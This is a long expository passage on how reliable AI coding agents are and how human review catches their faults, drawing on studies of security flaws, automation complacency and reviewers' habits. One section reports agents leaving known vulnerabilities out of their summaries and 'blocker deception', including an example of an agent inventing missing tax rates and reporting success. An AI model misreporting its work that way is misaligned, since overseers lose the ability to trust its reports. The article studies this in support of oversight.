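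Each task had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary check and one in which it did not. The researchers built the program and gave it an input known to crash the flawed code. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that built and handled the input without crashing in 91 percent of attempts when the similar code contained the check, but in only 42 percent when it did not. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average drop was 35 percentage points.

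Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap for every model, to 55 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Warning them not to copy bugs narrowed the gap without closing it. This is a problem for teams because maintainers reject code that ignores their conventions, and in an old codebase some of those conventions may be mistakes.

The 35-point drop comes from places that Sun and colleagues chose because a flaw was likely and similar code existed to copy, so it is not a general rate. In a second experiment, agents built new web applications alongside existing ones that they didn't need to read. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new ones that were both correct and secure by an average of only 3.4 points, compared with having no existing applications.

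### Whether newer models write safer code

Missing security checks are easier to measure than most silent errors because researchers can attack the finished program. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, did this to code from 32 models made by seven companies. They asked each model to write 100 versions of 119 short functions, without mentioning security, and ran separate tests for whether the functions worked and whether they withstood an attack.

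The table shows how often the main models from OpenAI and Google wrote a function that worked but failed the security test. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the differences the researchers report between generations.

| Company | 2024 model | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 30% | GPT-5, about 10% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 13% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 31% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 24% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 28% |

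Google's models improved more than its figures suggest. Only 69 percent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's functions worked, compared with 94 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and a function that doesn't work can't be counted as working but insecure. Among working functions, the insecure share fell from about 45 to about 30 percent. In all seven families, the newest main model wrote more working, secure code than the first one did.

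Upgrading to a newer model can still make code less secure. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna wrote less secure code than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, for most of the 16 weaknesses that the models handled worst. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, found a similar reversal in short Python programs by four Claude models. Scanners flagged no problems in 47 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's first drafts, compared with 35 percent of the newer Sonnet 5's. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 54 percent. Surikov chose requests that invite security mistakes, so everyday code should contain fewer of them.

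Surikov also cites an analysis by Wessling in which 45 percent of AI-written samples failed security tests and newer models did no better than older ones. The results for the seven families suggest that models now improve over two years, though any single release may be no better than the one before it.

A few weaknesses have barely improved, including log injection, which nearly every model's code still allowed. Suppose the shop logs each discount code a customer enters, one line per attempt. A customer could enter a code followed by a line break and the words "refund approved by manager", and the log would show what looks like a genuine second entry. The program can prevent this just by removing line breaks before it writes to the log. The models usually left this step out, and the discount code works the same without it.

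The programming language also makes a large difference. Many websites identify users with a signed digital token, and the program has to check the signature. Among functions that otherwise worked, 73 percent of those in Go got this check wrong, compared with 4 percent of those in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to name the signing method before it reads a token, so the models named it. Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models take the shortest path that the language or the request allows. If they are right, a team could prevent some flaws by giving the agent libraries in which the easiest option is safe. However, the study tested many of the individual weaknesses with only one or two tasks, and the models wrote isolated functions without being able to run or revise them.

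### Asking for secure code

The simplest remedy is to ask for secure code. Andročec wrote 100 descriptions of web applications and gave each one to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent built every application twice, once from the description alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, such as protecting passwords, checking user input and keeping secret keys out of the code.

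With the paragraph, the average number of scanner findings fell from about 20 per application to between 13 and 14, and the reduction was similar for both agents. Serious findings in the code that the agents wrote themselves fell by almost half, from 103 to 54.

But the agents also installed about twice as many packages, and the number of serious published warnings about those packages and the code they depend on rose from 198 to 344. Part of the increase came from features that nobody needed, apparently because the agents took "protect passwords" as an instruction to add password logins. In 38 comparisons where the description mentioned no user accounts, 36 of the applications built with the security paragraph included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 17 of those built without it.

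All the serious warnings that came only with the added packages were due to three packages. Twelve applications that used alternatives for the same jobs had no serious warnings, while 67 others averaged about five each. This suggests that a team should name the packages it wants as well as the protections. The evidence is tentative because Andročec noticed the pattern afterwards and twelve applications is a small sample.

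Scanner findings are also only possible vulnerabilities. Many of those that disappeared were missing security settings, which an agent can easily add when it builds an application from scratch. Securing changes to existing code is harder. Andročec cites SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests in existing projects, where only 11.8 percent of the best agent's solutions were secure and hints about the vulnerability did not help. Sun and colleagues had better results with newer models. When they added one sentence asking for good security practice, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate when working beside insecure code rose from 42 to 68 percent. That sentence is worth including, although about a third of attempts still failed.

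### Comparison with human programmers

People make all these mistakes too, and few of the studies show whether they make them less often than LLMs do. Nobody asked human programmers to build Andročec's 100 applications or to write the 119 functions. Trail of Bits says LLMs are nowhere near as reliable as people, but gives no figures. Sun and colleagues took their flaws from the projects' own history, so GPT-5.6 Sol scored its 91 percent beside secure code on tasks that the original programmers had got wrong. That doesn't show that the model is safer than those programmers, because the researchers chose only places where the programmers had failed.

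The fairest comparison is still the blind review in which open-source maintainers accepted AI patches less often than human ones, even when the AI patches had passed the tests. However, the models in that review date from 2025 or earlier. Andročec cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people who did not, but the experiment predates coding agents. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found reports of both better and worse quality. These studies don't support a single figure for how many more or fewer errors a current agent makes than a competent programmer.

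### What agents leave out of their reports

Sun and colleagues checked whether coding agents' final summaries warned the user when the agent had written a vulnerable function. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the problem in 11.8 percent of such cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9 percent. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 never did.

The agents could often find the flaw when asked. The researchers asked three of the models whether the code they had just written contained any bugs. GPT-6 Astra identified the specific flaw in 76 percent of cases, GLM 5.3 in 70 percent and Opus 5.5 in 64 percent. The researchers asked only agents that had written flawed code, so the figures don't show how often the question would produce a false alarm. But asking it takes one sentence, and a user who relies on the summary alone would miss most of these warnings.

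Newer models do not always report problems more fully than older ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions, but an agent's account of its own work remains weak evidence that the work is complete. If the shop asks an agent to add sales tax, and the agent finds the file of tax rates missing, fills in plausible rates and reports only that the feature works, the shop will charge the wrong tax until someone compares an invoice with the real rates.

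## Why is code that is usually right dangerous?

The number of errors that reach users depends on how many changes a team makes, how many of those changes are faulty, and how many of the faults get past the team's checks:

escaped errors = number of changes × share that are faulty × share of faults missed

A better model lowers the share of changes that are faulty. People who think partial reliability is dangerous argue that a better model also raises the share of faults that go unnoticed, because programmers check less carefully once the model is usually right. The number of changes also tends to grow, since each one takes less effort.

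An invented example shows how this could leave a team worse off. With a mediocre model, the team makes 100 changes, 40 of them faulty. The programmers expect trouble, so they read closely and miss only 10 percent of the faults, and 4 errors reach users. With a better model, the team makes 400 changes, and only 10 percent are faulty, which is again 40. But the programmers have relaxed and miss half of the faults, so 20 errors reach users.

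Most of that increase comes from the extra changes. The chance that any one change lets an error through rises only from 4 to 5 percent, and only because the programmers became five times as likely to miss a fault. The example therefore depends on how much real people's attention falls.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Psychologists studied this problem in factories and cockpits decades before LLMs existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked mainly at industrial plants where a computer controlled the process and a person stood by in case something went wrong. Engineers had installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check its work.

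Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people could stay attentive to a display for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. A classic remedy was to make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A rule that somebody must click "approve" on every pull request could fail in the same way.

The half-hour limit for watching a dial doesn't carry over directly to reading code, because every diff is new and the reviewer can set the pace and take a break. Bainbridge's broader claim, that operators stop monitoring a system effectively when it has worked acceptably for a long time, fits code better.

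People tend to check a system less carefully when it is usually right, which is called automation complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on it and concluded that it occurs when people have several things to do at once and their own tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Programmers who use AI are often in that position. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey about programming with and without AI, developers reported switching between tasks more often when they used AI. Someone who supervises five agents is probably at more risk than someone who supervises one and does nothing else.

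### Missing what is rare

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to search for a target in images somewhat like those on an airport baggage scanner. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that people missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

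People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but they miss fewer in total because there are far fewer to find. In 1,000 images, they would miss 500 × 0.07 = 35 targets if half the images contained one, and 10 × 0.30 = 3 if only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with ten people, who looked for a tool among other objects. As the share of images with a tool fell from 50 to 10 percent, the miss rate rose from 10 to 19 percent. It reached 31 percent when only 2 percent of images had a tool. The invented team's improvement from 40 to 10 percent is closest to the drop from 50 to 10, which roughly doubled the miss rate rather than multiplying it by five. If the team's miss rate had only doubled, 8 errors would have escaped from its 400 changes, up from the original 4, but the risk per change would have halved.

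Another ten people could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared. They missed 4, 10 and 10 percent of the tools at the three rates, and the differences were not statistically significant. People had often noticed the tool only after pressing the key for "no tool", since they took less than three seconds per image on average. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an x-ray, and Fleck and Mitroff cite a study in which rarity did not significantly affect radiologists' accuracy. A careful code reviewer has time to look twice too, so the experiments with quick, final answers probably exaggerate the effect on careful review. They may better reflect what happens when someone skims a diff and approves it.

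Professional experience doesn't remove the problem. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies in which radiologists and airport security officers behaved much like novices when targets were rare. Across this research, people can mostly still tell a target from other objects, but they want more evidence before they report one. In code review, the equivalent would be a reviewer who notices an odd line and lets it go because the agent is usually right.

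Several experiments found this shift only when people learned whether their answers were correct, which also taught them how rare the targets were. Code reviewers seldom get such clear feedback. They mostly see that merged code seems to work, and a silent error doesn't change that impression.

A particular kind of fault can also be rare even when faulty changes are common, because there are so many kinds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from an airport-security game with 78 illegal items. Thirty of the items appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, and players spotted these 27 percent of the time. They spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. A reviewer at the online shop, who has no list of faults to look for, might catch a wrong total every week but never have seen a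 discount code that forges a log entry.

### What programmers do when agents are usually right

There is much less direct evidence from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small Python tasks each and a coding agent whose answers the researchers had arranged in advance. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks on two, and passed them despite a silent error on the other two. The researchers warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

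Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent errors, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their alertness also seemed to fade quickly after a visible failure. They caught 12 of the 24 silent errors that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

Chance probably explains part of that gap. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and participants caught 39 percent of the silent errors before the visible failure, when they had no recent warning. The agent was also wrong on two thirds of the tasks, so the experiment can't show what happens when faults are rare. It does show that people can be confident and wrong even when an agent fails often.

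In real projects, reviewers approve more of agents' work as they gain experience with it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 400 people who wrote 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests on GitHub in the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Reviewers also wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone.

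The reviewers may have grown complacent, or they may have adjusted sensibly to agents that improved during 2025. Yu and colleagues think complacency is more likely because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also draw fewer comments, and the researchers had no measure of the code's quality, so they could not tell whether the share of faulty changes had fallen or the share of faults missed had risen. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, found that the comments people did write stayed as specific and as easy to act on as before, which is some evidence that reviewers had not stopped thinking about the code.

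### Losing the ability to check

One bad incident can make a team pay attention again, but it can't restore the understanding the team has lost. Someone who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change probably won't work. Spinellis (2026) points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that reviewing an agent's change has no such test. If the change passes the automated checks, the reviewer can approve it while wrongly believing that they understand it.

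In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized trial through a research program at Anthropic to see whether AI help affects learning. They recruited 52 developers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on understanding Trio's concepts and reading and debugging code that used it.

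The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percent of the available points (the paper gives the difference as 17 percent), and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, probably because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. People need debugging skills when an agent's code goes wrong.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

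| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
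| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. The comparison between the two halves of the trial is stronger because the researchers assigned people at random. But the trial measured how much people learned about a new library in about half an hour, not whether they lost skills they already had.

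People can also fail to understand code they have just produced with an AI agent. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their files, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users built more accurate sites in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. When they had to extend the site without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot users, despite starting from better code. Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand less. With the agent, novices built sites as accurate as those of stronger programmers, so a working site was no longer evidence that the student understood its code.

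Code written with AI can also be hard to remember. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 12 of 29 students who had used AI could not recall a single line of their program two days later, compared with 1 of 26 who had not. Forgetting it matters less if they can reread the code and understand it, but it would slow them down in an emergency.

AI does not always harm learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students who had access to AI while studying did better on a later test, and that a smaller gain remained after a week. Some students broke the test's rules, but there was still a gain when the researchers excluded them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares similar experiments, suggests that people who ask for explanations tend to learn, while those who ask for finished answers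 tend to do worse once they lose the AI. As in the Trio trial, though, people chose how to use the AI.

Programming skill seems to help people catch an agent's mistakes. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39 percent and beginners 17 percent. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the result fits a worry Bainbridge raised in 1983. The people who monitored automated plants then had learned their skills by running plants manually, and later generations would not have that experience. Most of today's senior reviewers likewise learned by writing code. If their successors mostly delegate that work, they could miss a larger share of faults even when they pay full attention. The experiments so far lasted between an hour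 and a week, which is too short to show whether this is happening.

### When a low fault rate is enough

The main reply is that human code is only partly reliable too, and people also review it imperfectly. If a model makes few enough mistakes, users will encounter fewer errors even though reviewers are less careful. Reviewing less carefully may even be sensible, because it leaves more time for work that needs more care. Few programmers read the machine instructions that a compiler produces, for example, because compilers so rarely get them wrong.

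By the formula, this reply is right when the share of faulty changes shrinks by a larger factor than the share of missed faults grows, because the risk per change then falls. The share of missed faults can't exceed 100 percent, so a low enough fault rate reduces the risk even if nobody reads the changes. The invented team originally let 4 errors through per 100 changes. If a model got only 3 percent of changes wrong, the team could stop reading them and let only 3 through.

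Complacency is more dangerous for teams that currently review well than for teams that review badly. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed about 60 percent of the silent errors. If a team misses 60 percent of all faults and switches to a model that makes 40 percent fewer, its code will be at least as safe per change as before, even if the team stops checking entirely.

A rising miss rate doesn't always mean complacency either. Suppose 36 of the invented team's original 40 faulty changes crashed immediately and the other 4 contained silent errors. If a better model eliminated only the crashes, the share of faults missed would rise from 10 to 100 percent, even though the programmers were just as careful and the same 4 errors escaped.

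The reply is weaker when the team makes more changes. If it makes 400 changes and misses half of the faulty ones, the share of faulty changes has to fall to 2 percent to keep the number missed at 4. The extra changes may be worth a few more errors, but each of those errors still affects customers.

An average fault rate can also hide where the faults are. Suppose an agent gets 98 percent of routine changes right but only 60 percent of unusual ones, and one change in ten is unusual. It will get about 94 percent of all changes right, yet more than two thirds of its faults will be in the unusual ones. If a reviewer relaxes because of the overall record, most of the faults they miss will be in unusual changes. *Some thoughts on LLM coding*, an essay by a programmer, argues that the trust people build with a colleague should never carry over to an LLM, which doesn't learn from their corrections.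 That goes too far, because a good record on one kind of task is evidence about similar tasks, though much weaker evidence about different ones.

The formula also counts every error equally. Twenty misplaced buttons may do less harm than one mistake that charges every customer the wrong tax. The harm depends partly on how quickly somebody can find and fix the mistake, and this takes longer if nobody on the team understands the code. Bainbridge saw the same difficulty in automated plants, and suggested that the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators rarely had to step in.

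## Does reading every line find the errors?

A reviewer can pay full attention to a change and still miss its faults. Reviewers find a fault by reading only if it shows in the code and they know enough to recognize it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted faults in small programs, and the developers who reviewed the programs typically found half of the faults.

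### What a careful reader does

Suppose an agent submits this function for the online shop's discount codes. Each code is worth $5 and works once.

```python
def apply_discount(order, code):
    discount = find_discount(code)
    if discount.used:
        return
    order.total = order.total - discount.amount
    discount.used = True
    save(discount)
    save(order)
```

The function looks up the discount code, stops if someone has already used it, subtracts the discount from the total, marks the code as used and saves both records. The names are clear, the steps follow a sensible sequence, and a $50 order comes to $45.

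A careful reader starts with what the change should do, because code is wrong only if it doesn't do what was intended. They then pick awkward inputs and trace them through the code. A $3 order, for example, comes to −$2 after the discount. If a customer mistypes the discount code, `find_discount` may return nothing, and the next line would crash. The reader can't tell whether this happens without opening that function, which isn't in the diff.

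Other things can go wrong while the program runs. If the database fails between the last two lines, the shop has marked the discount code as used but the customer still pays full price. If someone enters the same code on two orders at the same moment, both orders can pass the "used" check before either marks the code as used, and both get the discount.

The hardest step is looking for what is missing. The shop never discounts gift cards, but the function doesn't check for them. No line is wrong, so the reader has to remember the rule and notice that the function doesn't enforce it.

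Reviewers say that intent and missing rules are harder to judge when an AI wrote the code. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to help sort what programmers had written about review in articles and Reddit threads. A common complaint was that reviewers have to reconstruct the reasons for a change because no person had any. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Of the 158 who described AI pull requests as harder to approve than human ones, 40.5 percent mentioned missing knowledge of the project, the most common reason, and 29.7 percent mentioned unclear intent. Respondents were asked what made approval harder, which invited complaints, but they chose which complaints to make.

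Keeping the original request next to the code helps a little. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 practitioners saw code with a label that included the prompt supposedly used to generate it. Fourteen used the prompt in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. The prompt wouldn't help with the gift cards if its writer had forgotten them too.

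### How much reviewers found before LLMs

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described a method called inspection, in which about four people study the code separately and then go through it together in a meeting. In one early project, inspections of the design and code caught 82 percent of all the errors found. Teams covered roughly 100 to 150 lines an hour. At 125 lines an hour, a team would need nearly four hours for the typical 471-line solution in the ExpertCrowd-SWE benchmark, or about 15 hours of work for four people, not counting preparation.

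The 82 percent is a share of known errors, so the true share was lower if the code contained errors that nobody noticed. Fagan was also reporting on his own method. Most companies now use a much lighter process, in which one or two people read a diff on their own.

The best-known figures on reading speed for this lighter kind of review come from about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, published in 2006 by SmartBear, which sells review software. Reviewers who read more than about 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects per line than average, and SmartBear advised people to read more slowly than that and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. But nobody knew how many defects each change contained, so the study couldn't show what share the reviewers missed. Some may have read quickly because the code was simple and had few defects.

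Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the faults themselves, because they then know how many there are. Tufano and colleagues put 48 faults into 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. The faults included logic errors, duplicated code and comments that no longer matched the code, but no bugs that would obviously crash the program. All but one of the 29 participants were working as professional developers, and they had 11 years of programming experience on average. They could run the programs and a few basic tests.

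Reviewers working without AI help found a median of 50 percent of the planted problems. Those with more years of experience did no better. Different reviewers also commented on quite different lines, which suggests that a second reader would catch some of what the first misses.

These were short programs that the participants had never seen before, and real reviews differ in both respects. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) points out that most experiments on review use small changes to unfamiliar systems and leave out the conversation between author and reviewer. Someone who knows the shop's code would have a better chance with the gift cards than any participant in such an experiment, but they might also be reviewing their fifth file of the afternoon. Using a rough model of review data from before coding agents, Shape of Code's *impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022)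 estimated that comments fell by 16 percent with each successive file, so the fifth file would get about half as many as the first. Test files got 50 percent fewer comments than other files. Later files and test files may have had fewer problems, but a reviewer who skims the tests is less likely to notice that an agent has tested the wrong thing.

Tufano and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which 77 percent of the issues reviewers found concerned how easy the code would be to understand and change, and 23 percent concerned what it did. This fits Google's emphasis on code that other engineers can understand. It doesn't prove reviewers are bad at finding bugs, because programmers usually remove many bugs by running the code before review.

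### What people miss in AI-written code

In a 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code. Rahman and colleagues report that the experiment had 47 participants and that those with the assistant were more confident that their code was secure. The assistant was far weaker than a current agent, so the experiment is weak evidence about the security of today's code. The more recent *Looks Fine to Me* found the same false confidence.

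Professional developers can also overlook the kinds of security problems they know about. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 developers about security and then watched 14 of them build or debug something small with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks did not mention security, but each gave the developer a reason to think about it. Only two of the 14 caught a security problem the task hadn't pointed out.

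One of the two developers spotted a vulnerability immediately when reading the code. The AI's code for updating profiles took the user's ID from the submitted data, so anyone could have changed another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The other developer fixed the assigned bug and then asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. It raised attacks that overload a server, which the developer admitted not having thought of. The remaining 12 developers either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

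Bappy and colleagues asked people to complete a task, not to inspect code, so one in 14 doesn't measure how often careful review finds errors. One participant said he was satisfied with the result for the study but wouldn't have been in his job. None of them had more than five years of experience. Still, most of them didn't look for security problems, even though they had just spent part of an hour talking about security.

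A bug is easier to fix once a test has revealed it. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) gave 917 students in a first programming course an AI assistant that inserted small bugs into otherwise correct code. The students were more likely to succeed on their next attempt with these bugs than with code that was wrong because of their own prompts. But the course had warned them to expect mistakes, and they could run hidden tests that showed a failing case, so they didn't have to notice the bug by reading the code.

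Some evidence from real projects suggests that human involvement helps. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which covers sessions where people used coding agents for their own work, a security scanner flagged vulnerabilities in vibe-coded changes at about 3.2 times the rate for changes that people and agents wrote together. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of project people choose to vibe code. Writing some of the code also involves people more deeply than reading it, so the whole difference can't be attributed to review.

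None of these experiments measured how often a company's professional reviewers would find a fault in a current agent's pull request, which is what the company would most like to know. The professionals in Tufano's experiment reviewed human-written code. *Looks Fine to Me* included beginners and used answers arranged in advance. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files that their 32 practitioners read, but didn't count how many the practitioners found.

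### Whether plausible code is harder to review

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that an LLM's mistakes are harder to spot than a person's. People make mistakes for reasons such as inattention, misunderstanding or having too much to keep in mind, and a reviewer who thinks about the problem differently has a good chance of noticing them. An LLM is built to produce likely code, so its mistakes look much like the correct code around them.

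Spinellis also draws on a psychological finding called the illusion of explanatory depth. People who use sewing machines or can openers tend to think they understand how these work until someone asks them to explain. Clean code may produce the same illusion, because a reviewer who can easily follow every line may think they know why the code works as a whole.

Many programmers agree with him. One, quoted by Agarwal and colleagues, wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard." But others said they had become suspicious of AI code and read it more closely than a colleague's. Agarwal and colleagues present these opinions as hypotheses for other researchers to test.

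The argument is plausible but probably overstated. People also write faulty code that looks right, and the discount function would be just as convincing if a colleague had written it. Clear code can also make faults easier to find. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed revision to some code, and they accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. An agent that writes simple code might therefore help its reviewers, although open-source maintainers have often complained that agents' patches are long-winded.

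In the same experiment, some participants were told that a person had written the revision and others that an AI had, which made no detectable difference to their decisions. Khojah and colleagues labeled parts of entirely human-written code as AI-generated. Practitioners looked longer at those parts, up to 60 percent longer when the code was more complex. But their eye movements, which get shorter when people inspect something closely, stayed the same length, so they weren't reading more thoroughly.

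Neither experiment tests Spinellis's argument, because both changed only the label on the code. A fair test would compare real LLM mistakes with real human mistakes that do similar harm. The experiments do suggest that telling reviewers "an AI wrote this" is a weak safeguard. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that people may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change, so the safeguard would probably get weaker with use.

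### What reviewers say they look for

Reviewers sound much more cautious when they describe their own habits. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9 percent said they begin with less trust in an AI pull request than in a human one. They also gave different reasons for approving a change.

| Reviewers' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
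| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Run or inspect tests when checking difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite part of the difficult logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Block the change if some part remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Reviewers said they use tests more on AI-written code but are less willing to accept passing tests as a reason to approve it. This makes sense if the agent also wrote the tests. If the agent has no information about the gift-card rule, it will leave the rule out of both the function and the tests, and the tests will all pass.

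In the study by Yu and colleagues, 400 GitHub reviewers approved agents' pull requests more often as they gained experience with them. But Agarwal and colleagues looked at GitHub over a longer period and found that people had become less willing to merge agents' work unread. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests in their sample had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, much the same as for human-written ones.

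The person who reviews an agent's change is often the person who asked for it. In 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5 percent of human-written pull requests had no independent reviewer. The developer who started the agent knows what they wanted, which helps them check whether the code does it. But they are also the most likely to miss what the agent missed, because if they forgot to mention gift cards in the request, they may well forget them in the review. Agarwal and colleagues warn that agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depending on whether this developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

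### Does reading cost more than writing?

Programmers often complain that if they have to review every line an LLM writes, they might as well write the code themselves. Willison replied in 2025 that people who say this are admitting they have neglected the skill of reading other people's code, and advised them to practice.

Whether delegating code to a model saves time depends on how thoroughly the programmer reads the result, so two programmers could disagree about it simply because one of them skims. Suppose a programmer could write a 100-line change by hand in an hour. Delegating it takes 15 minutes to describe the task and correct the result, plus the time to read the code. At Cisco's 450 lines an hour, reading takes 13 minutes, so delegating saves about half an hour. At 125 lines an hour, the pace of a formal inspection, reading takes 48 minutes, so delegating is slightly slower than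 writing the change by hand.

The comparison also depends on how well the programmer knows the code, because someone who reads an agent's version still has to learn what they would have learned by writing it. In a study by Tufano and colleagues, participants who were given a list of every planted problem took about as long as those without one, because they still had to check each item against the code. This suggests that understanding the code takes up much of a reviewer's time.

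If a second person reviews every change, the team spends that review time no matter who wrote the code. Delegating to an agent adds only the time the first programmer needs to understand the agent's work. If the first programmer skips this step, the reviewer is the first human to read the code and has to do the work of both.

In 2025, the research organization METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The developers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they had expected it to make them faster and still believed afterwards that it had. Reviewing and correcting the AI's output took up only about 9 percent of their time, so reading alone doesn't explain the slowdown. They also rejected much of the AI's code after spending time requesting and reading it.

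The trial used models from early 2025, so it is no longer a good guide to current agents. METR began a follow-up later that year, and its estimates suggested a speedup. They were statistically uncertain, and METR considered them unreliable because developers had become reluctant to do tasks without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks they most wanted AI to help with. This would tend to make AI look less useful than it was.

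Better models reduce the time people spend on rejected code and corrections, but they don't make people read faster, so reading takes up a larger share of the remaining time. Programmers quoted by Agarwal and colleagues conclude that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents that write thousands of lines an hour. An agent writing 2,000 lines an hour would keep more than four people reading full-time at Cisco's limit, or 16 at an inspection pace. At those rates, a company can't have both unlimited output and a careful reader for every line, so it's important to know what the reading achieves.

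### Which faults reading catches

Reading works best when the fault is in the changed lines and breaks an expectation the reader already has. Such faults include confusing names, comments that contradict the code, and functions that do the same thing twice, and tests seldom catch these. Some serious security holes are also easy to spot this way. The profile code in Bappy's experiment worked for honest users, so an ordinary test would have passed, but a developer who knew never to trust an ID sent by the user saw the problem at once.

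Reading works much less well when the evidence of an error is outside the lines under review. A reviewer who sees only the website's discount calculation can't tell that the phone app has a second copy. The diff also doesn't show that the shop has a rule about gift cards, that a colleague has just switched prices from dollars to cents, or that a newly installed package has a published security warning. Timing errors, such as one discount code being used on two orders at once, are in the lines themselves, but to find them the reviewer has to imagine two copies of the program running together.

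Reviewers also miss many faults that they could have seen. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs that people had discovered only after merging the change. The best AI reviewer caught 64.2 percent of them, so most of those bugs could have been found during review.

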